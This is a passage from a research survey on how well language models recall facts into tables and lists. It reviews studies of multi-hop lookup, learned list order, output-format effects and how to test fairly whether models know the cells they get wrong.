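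The contrast suggests that these models can follow a chain quite well but have trouble retrieving its links from their weights as they go. This fits the account of early and late layers, since attention makes facts in the prompt available to every layer. Neither test includes the leading closed models of late 2026, which may well score above 64%.

Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 base models, which learn to continue text but get no further training as assistants, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and said who was born in the same year as whom, and the model had to complete a sentence with the right year. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, while other models did no better than the 33% expected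 from guessing among three years. Yu and colleagues found a similar failure in a 7-billion-parameter assistant model, which failed 32 of 36 problems even though the prompt contained every fact and the model answered each simpler question correctly.

Training can also improve this ability. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the same 7-billion-parameter model for correctly answering questions that combined two or four dates, its failure rate on four-date questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its knowledge of the individual facts hardly changed. Its failure rate on eight-date questions fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%, but longer training that included eight-date questions reduced it to 36.0%. The model seems to have learned how to combine particular numbers of facts more than it learned a method that works for any number.

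### Family relations and encyclopedia links

Two other 2026 studies give contrasting impressions of how well models handle relations. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) uses the Personal Relation Task, in which a prompt describes six people and who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child. The model must either identify the person meant by a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" or write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). The researchers tested five models from 2024 and 2025, and tested 32 people on only the shortest phrases.

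The models wrote the right formula 95.0% of the time and found the right person 79.8% of the time. People were better at finding the person (82.8%) than at writing the formula (71.1%). The models found the right person about 93% of the time when the prompt used ordinary names and words. When it used arbitrary letters instead, they did so 66.1% of the time, and accuracy generally fell as phrases got longer.

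Models can therefore combine relations they read in a prompt, even in phrases they are unlikely to have seen before. But the prompt included an example solved step by step, and the researchers told the models to answer in the same format. The models could write down each intermediate person, so the high scores are evidence of what they can do with written steps.

Boudourides (2026), in *A Multi-Source Framework for Relational Validation of Large Language Models*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about relations stored in a model's weights. He treated the cross-references in ten specialized encyclopedias, on subjects from Michel Foucault to Roman recipes, as links between concepts. He gave GPT-4 each entry's title and asked which other entries it would refer to if it were writing an encyclopedia. GPT-4's F1 scores for these links averaged less than 0.05. Its best result, for an encyclopedia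 of American hate groups, had a precision of 65% and a recall of 8%. For two encyclopedias, it produced no matching links.

Boudourides describes this as a "relational deficit", in which a model can discuss concepts but cannot reproduce the links between them. The evidence for it is weak. The study did not score how well GPT-4 knew the concepts. It counted a link only if GPT-4 gave the exact name of an entry, without having seen the list of entries, so a reasonable synonym counted as a miss. Cross-references also reflect an editor's choices, so there is no single right answer to which entries belong beside "power" in a book on Foucault, as there is for the capital of Germany. The study tested one old model with one prompt.

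The encyclopedia study is the closest to listing a table's rows, because both require a model to produce a long set of names from memory. It suggests that a short open-ended prompt will get a short list, which is weak evidence about whether the rest of the names are in the weights.

### From chains to tables

Filling in a plain table doesn't require chaining lookups, because each cell takes one lookup from the row's key, independent of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could give two attributes of a person in one answer almost perfectly, provided the training biographies had varied the wording and order of the facts.

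Greenblatt's tests show that models do much better on independent lookups than on chains, in which one lookup depends on the result of another. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these without writing anything first, although it did worse than Opus 4 (31%) on two-hop questions. When the questions instead asked for the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, which adds a dependent lookup, its score fell to 7.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

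A weakness at chaining therefore can't explain why a model gets an area wrong, drops football players from a wide table or stops after 51 counties. Two-hop tests also don't measure row alignment, since each requires only one answer about one starting point. Allen-Zhu and Li did find one effect that may matter for plain tables. When the biographies always gave a person's employer before the employer's city, the model could state them in that order but often failed when it had to give the city first. In the football experiment, surnames were most accurate in the first column, which may reflect a similar dependence on order.

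Joins fit this explanation better. A table listing physicists and the capitals of their countries of birth requires a two-hop lookup in every row, but only if it omits the country. If a country column comes before the capital column, the model writes "Germany" and can then look up Berlin from the text. Written reasoning works for the same reason, because once a word is in the text, it passes through every layer from the bottom, and the next lookup can use the same layers as a question about a single fact. Column order could therefore decide whether a join is easy or hard. Researchers could test this by requesting the same joins with and without the intermediate column. In RelationalFactQA, GPT-4.1 did about as well on joins as on other questions, so hidden two-hop lookups were probably not a major obstacle there.

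Filters raise a different problem. To list Americans born in 1937, a model can search backwards from the year to the names, which the reversal curse makes difficult unless its training text included such lists. Or it can recall Americans and check each one's birth year. When the name comes before the year in the row, the model has to do that check without first writing the year. Allen-Zhu and Li's models did badly at this kind of hidden classification, which could explain why GPT-4.1 included Americans born in other years.

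The scores from RelationalFactQA support this only in part. GPT-4.1 did much worse on filtered tables than on whole ones, but its scores did not improve when software did the filtering. They should have improved if hidden filtering was the main obstacle. But the model also had to list a broader set of rows under that method, which may have canceled out the benefit, and mismatches in wording would have lowered the scores under both methods.

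Counting and sorting are harder to do silently than listing. In a separate test, Detkov and colleagues gave models a network of 50 to 60 points and asked about the neighbors of one point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron listed all the neighbors correctly 71% to 100% of the time but gave the correct number only 43% to 69% of the time. A model could fail in the same way when asked for the number of counties in each state, because the table contains only the totals, not the counties the model would need to count.

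Yu and colleagues asked questions about dates that resemble sorting and filtering. In one type, Qwen3-8B had to put events in order. With its thinking mode off, it failed 13 of 14 such questions with four events, although it knew all the dates. With thinking on, it failed 4% of the ordering questions across all lengths. Even with thinking off, the model could write up to four sentences of explanation, so the failures were not entirely due to having to work out the order without showing any steps. It may have needed more room to write out the dates and compare them.

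Thinking helped much less with questions about which of several events came after a given one, a task similar to filtering by date. Even with thinking, Qwen3-8B failed 53% of them. Reasoning helped more with Greenblatt's chained questions, and Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of them correctly when it could reason in writing.

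## Learned list order and output format

Most lists of US states are alphabetical, and most lists of the chemical elements run from hydrogen upward. A model that learns by predicting the next word may therefore learn such a set as a sequence, much as people learn the alphabet and then struggle to recite it backwards. This would explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models often failed to give a person's attributes in an order they had not seen in training. If so, models may struggle only with tables whose order or format differs from the text they have read.

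Early evidence for this came from *Beyond Memorization* (2024), which tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models could reproduce memorized text in sequence but had trouble recalling a passage from the middle. Letting a model recite the text first helped, as did varying the order of the text in training.

### Thirty-seven lists

A set's canonical order is the order in which people usually list its members. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on this order. They chose 37 sets with a stable membership, from the six Nobel Prize categories to 267 popes, and assigned each the order that Wikipedia and similar sources most often use. The national parks of the United States are listed alphabetically, for example, and the James Bond films chronologically. Thirteen sets have fewer than 15 members, fifteen have 15 to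 50, and nine have more than 50.

Each prompt asked for a complete bulleted list. The researchers then wrote the start of the model's answer in one of four ways, and the model had to continue from there:

- They gave no items, so the model began the list itself.
- They gave the first item in canonical order, such as Mercury for the planets.
- They gave one item from a random position.
- They gave several items in random order, and averaged the results of 25 shuffles.

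The scoring ignored order, so a complete list earned full marks however the model arranged it. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for the nine largest sets and the four sizes of Google's Gemma 3:

| Model | No starting item | First item | One random item | Several shuffled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.9 | 82.6 | 72.8 | 48.2 |
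| Gemma 3 27B | 85.1 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 57.5 |

Shuffling the items lowered the scores of all four models, more on large sets than on small ones. Gemma 3 12B fell from 80.9 to 48.2 on large sets, but only from 92.5 to 84.7 on sets with fewer than 15 members. Models from the Llama family, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B showed the same general pattern. When asked for the 16 German states, Gemma will most likely list all of them alphabetically, but when it has to continue from nine states in random order, it tends to leave out Bremen.

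Without any help, Gemma 3 12B and 27B could list most members of sets as long as the periodic table. But most of these sets are very well known, and scores were much lower on KnowledgeBerg, another test of listing.

The drop from 80.9 to 48.2 probably overstates the effect of order. A model continuing a shuffled list has to depart from the usual sequence and also work out which members are missing from a selection it didn't make. Schrader and colleagues did not start any lists with several items in canonical order, which would have separated the two difficulties. Comparing the first item with one random item is a fairer test of order, since the model gets one item in both cases. On large sets, the random item lowered the four models' scores by 11.8, 16.6, 9.8 and 1.8 points, from smallest to largest. A single item out of place therefore made little difference to the 27-billion-parameter model,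 and the much larger models of late 2026 may be no more sensitive.

The benefit of supplying the first item is also less consistent than the paper suggests. In three of the twelve combinations of model and set size, the model did better without it, although the researchers write in the caption of their summary chart that supplying it always achieved the best results. Gemma 3 12B scored 89.7 without a first item and 87.4 with one on sets of 15 to 50 members, and its average over all 37 sets works out to about 88.5 without and 87.9 with. Smaller models gained more from the first item, but part of the gain may be unrelated to order. A first item also shows the model the expected format. Without one, models often added remarks or wrote full sentences, which can prevent the scoring software from recognizing a correct name.

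### Reading a model's predictions partway through

To find out why order matters, Schrader and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally turns its internal state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to the state after an earlier layer. Researchers can then rank all the tokens by score and see where "Venus" or "Saturn" falls at that layer. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, so the lens gives 48 successive rankings for each token the model writes.

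When the list of planets began with Mercury, the other seven planets started to rise toward the top of the ranking around layer 20. Later layers then arranged them in something like the usual order. The researchers measured how closely the two orders agreed with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's place in the canonical order and its place in the model's ranking. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. If a model ranked the seven remaining planets correctly except for swapping Venus and Earth, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 1 − 12/336, or 0.96.

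Across 12 of the sets, the choice of starting item made little difference to ρ up to about layer 25 or 30. After that, ρ was around 0.5 when the list started with the first item, and lower the further down the order the starting item came from. When the list started with the last item, the model seems to have lost the order altogether rather than reversed it, since ρ was not strongly negative. This resembles the reversal curse.

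Schrader and colleagues propose that models produce a list in three phases, first retrieving the candidates, then sorting them, then selecting the next one to write. The evidence for retrieval is fairly direct, since the right names rise together in the ranking. The evidence for sorting is weaker. If Venus usually comes soon after Mercury in the training text and Neptune much later, a model that predicts nearby words would score Venus higher without a separate sorting step. A correlation of 0.5 also means the candidates are far from fully sorted. The researchers observed the internal states but did not change them, so they could not show that the ordering inside the model determines what it writes.

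### Champions who never reach the top

The researchers also tracked the order in which the model listed the 34 Formula 1 world champions. When the list began with Giuseppe Farina, the first champion, the model named the others mostly in chronological order. When it began with Max Verstappen, the most recent, the model followed neither chronological nor reverse order and named fewer drivers.

Some champions were missing even from the list that began with Farina. Three of them ranked high among the candidates for much of the time the model was writing the list, especially early on, but never ranked first. If the software always picks the top-ranked token, a driver who comes second at every step never appears. The model also needs a token to end the list, so it stops as soon as that token outranks every remaining name.

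This is the most concrete explanation so far of how a model could leave out a row for an entity its weights contain. It could apply to the football players missing from the wide table, but nobody has examined a model's internal state in that case. Schrader and colleagues suggest that researchers could use these scores to detect missing items.

However, a high rank does not prove that the model knew the driver was a champion. Stirling Moss, who never won the title, might also rank high because so many texts about Formula 1 mention him. The researchers identified each driver by the first token of the name, which several drivers can share. They also did not report how the model answered when asked about the missing champions individually, so a composition gap is possible but not confirmed.

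### Suppressing answers already given

A model must also avoid writing the same item twice. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B do this when they name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The study analyzed only cases where all three answers were correct, which made up about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors.

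They applied the logit lens separately to the two main parts of each layer, which are attention and a feed-forward network that processes the information at one position. When the model listed Chinese cities, the process worked roughly as follows:

1. In the middle layers, attention carried information about China to the position where the model would write the next city.
2. The feed-forward networks raised the scores of all three cities, including any that the model had already written.
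3. From about layer 28, attention lowered the scores of the cities already in the list, and the feed-forward networks strengthened this effect.

If the model had written "Beijing", both Beijing and Shanghai rose in the ranking, and then Beijing fell. To check that the model depended on the country and its earlier answers, Yan and Jia added random noise to its representation of one or the other, then restored parts of its original internal state. At the most important points, this changed the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. Earlier answers also helped raise the scores of new ones, so the model uses the list so far as a cue as well as a record of what to avoid, which fits the idea of a learned sequence.

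This is much harder in a table of 3,000 counties, where the model may have to suppress thousands of earlier names. Three-item lists are too short to show whether suppression weakens as the list grows, which would cause repeated rows. Suppression could also be too broad. If the model suppresses "Washington" after writing one Washington County, it might be less likely to list the others. Yan and Jia tested neither possibility and did not examine wrong answers.

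### Two accounts of the same fact

Even an answer with only two items may be incomplete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions about facts on which sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. Pan, Lu and colleagues searched for such disagreements in web pages that ordinary quality filters would remove from training data, and kept a question only if other public sources supported both answers. They instructed each model to give all the values it recalled if reputable sources differed.

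The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. On the other 2.4%, it gave neither account or added a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave both on about 50%. By this measure, the best models nearly always recalled something about the fact but often left out one of the accounts.

How often an account appears online seems to affect whether models include it. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in a large web collection that supported each account, using the collection as a rough substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, the share of complete answers was about 15 percentage points higher. When support for the more common account was higher by that amount, models were less likely to fail completely but more likely to give only that account. This is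 an effect of frequency rather than order, and it suggests that models may also omit the rarer members of a list.

A model can omit an account that its weights contain. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3.5 2B gave 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year and added that some sources suggest 1817. With thinking on, it gave only 1818, as the generally accepted year. Its weights evidently contained both dates, and the extra reasoning led it to drop one. Thinking usually helped larger models, however, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points. Some of the less common accounts are also mistakes or refer to something slightly different. Answers that included both dates for Mother Teresa typically explained that 27 August was her baptism, so giving only 26 August may have been justified. Omissions from a list of counties are easier to interpret as errors because the list has an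 agreed membership.

### Tables that resemble the training text

If models rely on a learned list order, they should do well on tables that many web pages already contain, such as the chemical elements with their symbols and atomic numbers. They should find it harder to list the same elements by melting point or to continue from a random selection of them. If they instead had no general mechanism for combining facts, they should struggle with any table, even one whose values they know individually.

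Two results from RelationalFactQA fit this prediction. GPT-4.1 did far better on whole tables than on filtered ones, which often contain a subset that few pages list. In the football experiment, the surname column was most accurate when it came first, and published squad lists usually start with a player's name or number.

Berkovitch and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B gave better values when it generated whole tables than when it was prompted cell by cell. Learned order may also help explain this result. The model may have seen some of those tables in training, and each finished row could then have helped it recall the next. Prompts for single cells would remove that advantage. GPT-4o didn't show the same pattern, so this can't be true of every model.

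All this evidence is hard to interpret because familiar tables usually contain familiar facts. A model could do well on a table of the elements because it knows each value, and badly on an unusual table because it doesn't. Researchers could separate the effect of learned order from knowledge of the facts by asking for the same rows and columns in several orders and checking each value individually. Accuracy should fall by a similar amount in every order if models have a general inability to combine facts, but least in the usual order if they rely on a learned one. Schrader and colleagues kept the set the same and varied the starting items, but they tested lists of names without attributes.

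### When the fields are fixed

The form of a request can also change which facts a model gives. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to give everything they knew about a subject as triples, such as "Martin Luther King, birth date, 15 January 1929". Their benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia, and the main experiments used 500 of them. Precision was the share of a model's triples that Wikipedia or other web pages supported, and recall was the share of reference facts extracted from those sources that the model's triples covered. None of the 20 models tested in September and October 2026 had recall above 35%.

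They then gave three models six different prompts. Some let the model choose its own properties, while others told it to use the vocabulary of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a standard for labeling data on web pages. The strictest prompts also included a fixed list of permitted properties. These are the results for Schema.org:

| Model | Precision: no fixed list | Recall: no fixed list | Precision: fixed list | Recall: fixed list |
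|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 22.2% | 83.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 22.8% | 75.0% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 9.6% | 63.5% | 6.9% |

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that fixed schemas raise precision and lower recall. The fixed list seems to cause most of this effect. With the list, GPT-5.4 gave about 8 triples per subject instead of 22. Llama 4 Scout is a partial exception, since its overall F1 was slightly higher with the fixed Schema.org list (0.124) than with the benchmark's standard open prompt (0.114).

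The rule limiting which properties a model can use probably causes much of the lost recall. If the permitted properties don't include a building's architect, a model that obeys the list cannot name the architect, and the score counts this as a missing fact. A closed-book table also has fixed columns, but its score includes only the facts that belong in them. The BeQu results therefore don't show that a model recalls fewer facts when it has to fit them into a table. They also don't show whether models recall more in ordinary prose, because every prompt asked for triples.

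### JSON and free text

Satriani et al. and Berkovitch et al. both required answers in JSON. If models answer less accurately in JSON than in ordinary text, some of the table errors in these studies may come from the format. Asking for JSON can change what a model writes, and the software may also block any token that would break the format.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on ten models. The six open-weight models usually lost accuracy with these formats on math, science and logic questions, with science the least affected. Most of the loss came from the instruction to use a format rather than from software that enforces it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano,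 lost little or nothing as long as the format was not enforced.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the cause. Across three open models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement should not hurt if the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. At each step, the software removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the rest. The probability of the correct answer becomes

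P(correct, enforced) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step along the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, a permitted wrong token 0.3 and a forbidden token 0.2. Z is then 0.8, and the right token's probability rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Since Z can't exceed 1, enforcement can't lower the probability of the correct answer, provided the rules permit that answer.

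The proof counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, so a model that must write JSON gets no credit for "The area is 9,224 square miles", even though the sentence is correct. The proof therefore shows that enforcement does no harm once a user requires JSON, but requiring JSON may still do harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. The large loss for Llama 3.1 8B does not fit this result, and may reflect a difference in scoring or in the rules the software enforced.

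Most of these tests measure reasoning, while filling in a table cell mainly requires recall. Of the tests that Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used, the closest to a test of knowledge is MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, here on law, physics and philosophy. Asking for JSON changed the scores as follows:

| Model | Change in accuracy with JSON |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.3 points |
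| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.3 points |
| GPT-4o | −10.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −19.3 points |

Fan argues that formatting competes with the task for a model's limited capacity, so it does little harm until the task is near the limit of what the model can do. On hard math problems, letting models reason freely before writing any JSON recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Haiku lost accuracy largely because its answers reached the length limit, which could also happen with wide tables in JSON.

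The JSON requirement may therefore have lowered some older table scores, especially for GPT-4o, but it probably matters less for newer models. It can't explain why Berkovitch and colleagues found little difference between whole tables and single cells, since all their prompts asked for JSON. It could affect a comparison between a table in JSON and a single question in plain language, such as the one about Maricopa County, because the format changes along with the number of facts. Researchers could test this by also asking for the single facts in JSON and the same table in free text.

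## Whether models know the cells they get wrong

Explanations of the composition gap predict different results when someone asks the model separately about a cell it got wrong. If the model can't reliably retrieve the fact, it should get the cell wrong about as often as it did in the table. If the problem is working memory, diluted attention, a missing mechanism or an unfamiliar order, the model should usually do better, because a single question removes most of these difficulties.

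Satriani and colleagues report that models do better when prompted for cells one at a time, but the only example they give is the area of Maricopa County. Berkovitch and colleagues found little consistent improvement from this method. Their published scores are averages, which don't show how often a model got the same cell right with one method and wrong with the other.

### A fair test

A fair test covers every cell in the correct table, including those the model got right, and prompts the model for each cell both alone and as part of the table. The composition gap is then the model's accuracy when prompted for the cells alone, minus its accuracy on the same cells in the table.

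The tester has to make each request several times because the answers vary between attempts. The wording should vary too, especially at temperature zero, where repeating the same prompt adds little.

The two prompts also need to match in wording, output format, and the amount of thinking they allow. If the table prompt has a column called "area" and the single question asks for "total area in square miles", the model may do better on the single question only because it is clearer. Even a short instruction can matter a little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of closed-book questions.

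Missing rows are harder to test than wrong values, because any question about a row's key gives the model a hint. To check whether a model knows that Giuseppe Farina was a Formula 1 champion, a tester can ask whether Farina won the title, which supplies the name, or who won it in 1950, which supplies the year. Either question is easier than producing the name in a list of 34 champions, so testers should report cells lost to missing rows separately from wrong values.

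No published study seems to have run this whole test on tables, though some draw conclusions about recall without it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, gave models 9,045 closed-book questions that each require a list of 3 to 10 items. GPT-5.4 had the best score without thinking, an F1 of 36.5%. They concluded that recall was the main obstacle because scores rose sharply when they supplied the Wikipedia page with the answer. But they did not ask for the same facts singly, so the models might have been able to give some of the missing items if asked about them separately.

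### Why one correct answer proves little

Suppose a model recalls each of 100 cells 60% of the time, whether or not the cell is in a table. It will get about 60 cells right in the table and 40 wrong. If a tester asks for the 40 wrong cells again, one at a time, the model will get about 24 of them right. There is no composition gap in this example, but the tester might conclude that the model knew most of the cells it got wrong and failed to assemble them.

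Asking again only about the wrong cells is a mistake. The model got many of them wrong by bad luck, and their accuracy can only go up. If the tester also asked again about the 60 correct cells, the model would get about 24 of them wrong, cancelling out the gain.

The table below compares this model with an invented one that has a real gap of 20 points.

| Out of 100 cells | No gap | Gap of 20 points |
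|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 36 | 30 |
| Right only when asked alone | 24 | 30 |
| Right only in the table | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong both ways | 16 | 30 |
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy in the table | 60% | 40% |
| Share of wrong table cells that are right when asked alone | 60% (24 of 40) | 50% (30 of 60) |

Asking a model again only about the cells it got wrong gives a higher figure for the model with no gap. Using this measure to compare models can therefore be misleading.

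A single example such as Maricopa is even weaker evidence. If a model recalls a fact 60% of the time, both alone and in a table, it will get the fact wrong in the table but right when asked for it alone in 24% of cases (0.4 × 0.6). At that rate, a list of 3,246 counties would produce about 780 examples like Maricopa even with no composition gap.

The evidence for a gap is the imbalance between cells the model gets right only when asked for them alone and cells it gets right only in the table. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only these two counts. If there were no gap, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, uses this method to count the questions that a change of prompt "broke" and "fixed".

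McNemar's test treats cells as independent, but a model that drops one county loses every cell in its row. Resampling whole tables instead of single cells is therefore a safer way to measure the uncertainty.

### The same facts in short and long answers

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used a similar design, but with prose instead of tables. It covered 600 subjects from 15 Wikipedia categories, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each subject, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five factual questions and one long question that combined them. For the Punic Wars, the short questions included when the first war took place and which two powers fought. The long question was to discuss the wars and cover all five points, much like a request for one table row with five columns.

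The researchers checked the 3,600 questions by hand and found problems in 77. They then tested 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 92.0% of the short ones and 94.8% of the long ones. Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right on both the short and the long questions, and all but the two smallest did better on the short ones.

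For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts received the same grade whether the model was asked for them alone or in a long answer. Two wrong answers count as a match even if they differ, and every model got more facts wrong both ways than right both ways. Still, if a model had a 40% chance of getting any fact right in each form, and the two results were unrelated, the grades would match only 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). So when a model missed a fact in the long answer, it usually also missed it when asked alone, as the recall explanation predicts.

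The remaining 22% to 27% of the facts were right in one form and wrong in the other. Most of these were right only in the short form, which is evidence of a composition gap. But the gap is smaller than the share of mismatches. For example, if a model got 15% of the facts right only in the short form and 10% right only in the long form, 25% of the facts would be mismatched, but the model's accuracy would differ by only 5 points between the two forms.

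The researchers took one answer to each question and always chose the most probable token. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from the change of wording rather than the number of facts requested. Two differently worded short questions would probably also give mismatched answers for some facts, and the rate of those mismatches would be a useful baseline.

### Position and runs of correct answers

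In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact the question asked for to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests places a growing load on the model. If so, models should make more errors in the later columns of a wide table.

But they do not report, for each position, how accurately the models answered the same questions when asked them one at a time. The model that wrote the questions may have started with the basic facts about each subject and moved on to details, which would make the fifth fact harder to recall in any form. The researchers could check this with the answers they already have. A stricter test would shuffle the five requests and see whether accuracy depends on the position or the fact.

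Accuracy also depended on the answers just before. It was about 30% with no run of correct answers and 57% after four correct answers in a row. It was 45% with no run of wrong answers and 24% after three wrong answers in a row. The researchers call this momentum and conclude that correct answers reinforce later ones while errors build up.

The same pattern would appear if some subjects were better known than others. This is likely, because the dataset deliberately mixes popular and obscure pages. Suppose a model gets each fact right 60% of the time for half of the subjects and 20% of the time for the other half, and that no answer affects the next. The chance of four correct answers is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, for a well-known subject and 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, for an obscure one. After four correct answers, the subject is therefore almost certainly well known, and the fifth answer has about a 60% chance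 of being correct.

This invented model comes close to all four of the reported figures:

| Answers just before | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if only the subjects differ |
|---|---|---|
| No run of correct answers | 30% | 33% |
| Four correct in a row | 57% | 60% |
| No run of wrong answers | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong in a row | 24% | about 25% |

The run effect is therefore not good evidence that one answer influences the next. Some influence is still possible, since other researchers have found that models sometimes defend a wrong claim with further false ones. To measure it, a tester could write the first four answers for the model, correct in one version and wrong in another, and compare its accuracy on the fifth. Applied to tables, this test would show whether a wrong value early in a row makes the later cells less accurate.

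### Different components for mismatched answers

The researchers also looked inside four Qwen models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 30 facts that it got right in both forms and 30 that it got right in only one. They switched off each attention head and feed-forward network in turn and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the answer. They used the results to find a minimal set of components for each answer, then compared these sets between the two forms.

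The sets overlapped somewhat more when both answers were right. Shared components made up 31.6% of all components in either set, compared with 27.2% for mismatched answers. A simple classifier using six such similarity measures predicted whether a pair matched with about 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

This shows that mismatched answers involve somewhat different processing, but not why. In a mismatched pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so the model is usually writing different words, which could engage different components whatever caused the error. The analysis covers at most five facts, so it is also weak evidence about wide tables.

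### Up to twenty questions in one prompt

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, dealt with chance more carefully. They asked each model every question three times on its own and kept only the questions it always answered correctly. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these unrelated questions in one prompt and measured accuracy on each question over five attempts.

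Choosing questions that a model got right creates the opposite bias to choosing cells it got wrong. Suppose half of the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and half have a 30% chance. If researchers keep only the questions the model answers correctly three times in a row, it will answer those correctly only about 88% of the time on the next attempt. Researchers who assumed 100% accuracy on these questions would find a drop of about 12 points even if combining the questions did no harm. Li and colleagues avoided this by remeasuring single-question accuracy in new attempts.

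Accuracy fell on most kinds of question when models had to answer several at once. Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, when it had to answer ten together. This was probably because models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. Reasoning per question was roughly proportional to kᵐ, where k is the number of questions and m had a median of −0.54 across models and datasets. With ten questions, each received about 29% of the reasoning it would have received alone. Accuracy fell most on the questions that needed the most reasoning.

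Accuracy did not fall on OneWordQA, the researchers' own set of factual questions with one-word or numerical answers. Of their eight datasets, it most resembles filling in table cells. The result suggests that recalling up to 20 well-known facts in one answer is no harder than recalling them separately. It also counts against the idea that a general working-memory limit causes errors as soon as a model has to give several facts.

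A table request is harder than this test in some ways. The prompt contained every question in full, so the models did not have to list the entities themselves. The selection required three correct answers in a row, which removed most of the facts that a model recalls only some of the time. A fact with a 60% chance of a correct answer passes only 22% of the time. Such facts may be common in tables, and this test can't show whether a table makes them harder to recall.

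### Encoding, recall and recognition

Calderon and colleagues, of Google Research and the Technion, measured how common such half-accessible facts are. Their test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. They ran 13 models with and without thinking and graded more than 4 million responses. The questions measure three abilities, which the team calls encoding, recall and recognition.

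The encoding test gives the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. One passage describes how three former members of another band formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson, and it stops just before Paterson's name. A second version gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. The model passes if it succeeds in either version.

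Recall means retrieving an encoded fact without that passage. Two questions ask for the band's bassist and two for the band the bassist helped form, and the model must answer all four correctly. Recognition means picking the right answer from four options, where the wrong ones are plausible, such as James Grant, the band's singer.

The results for four of the models show how far encoding and recall can differ:

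| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

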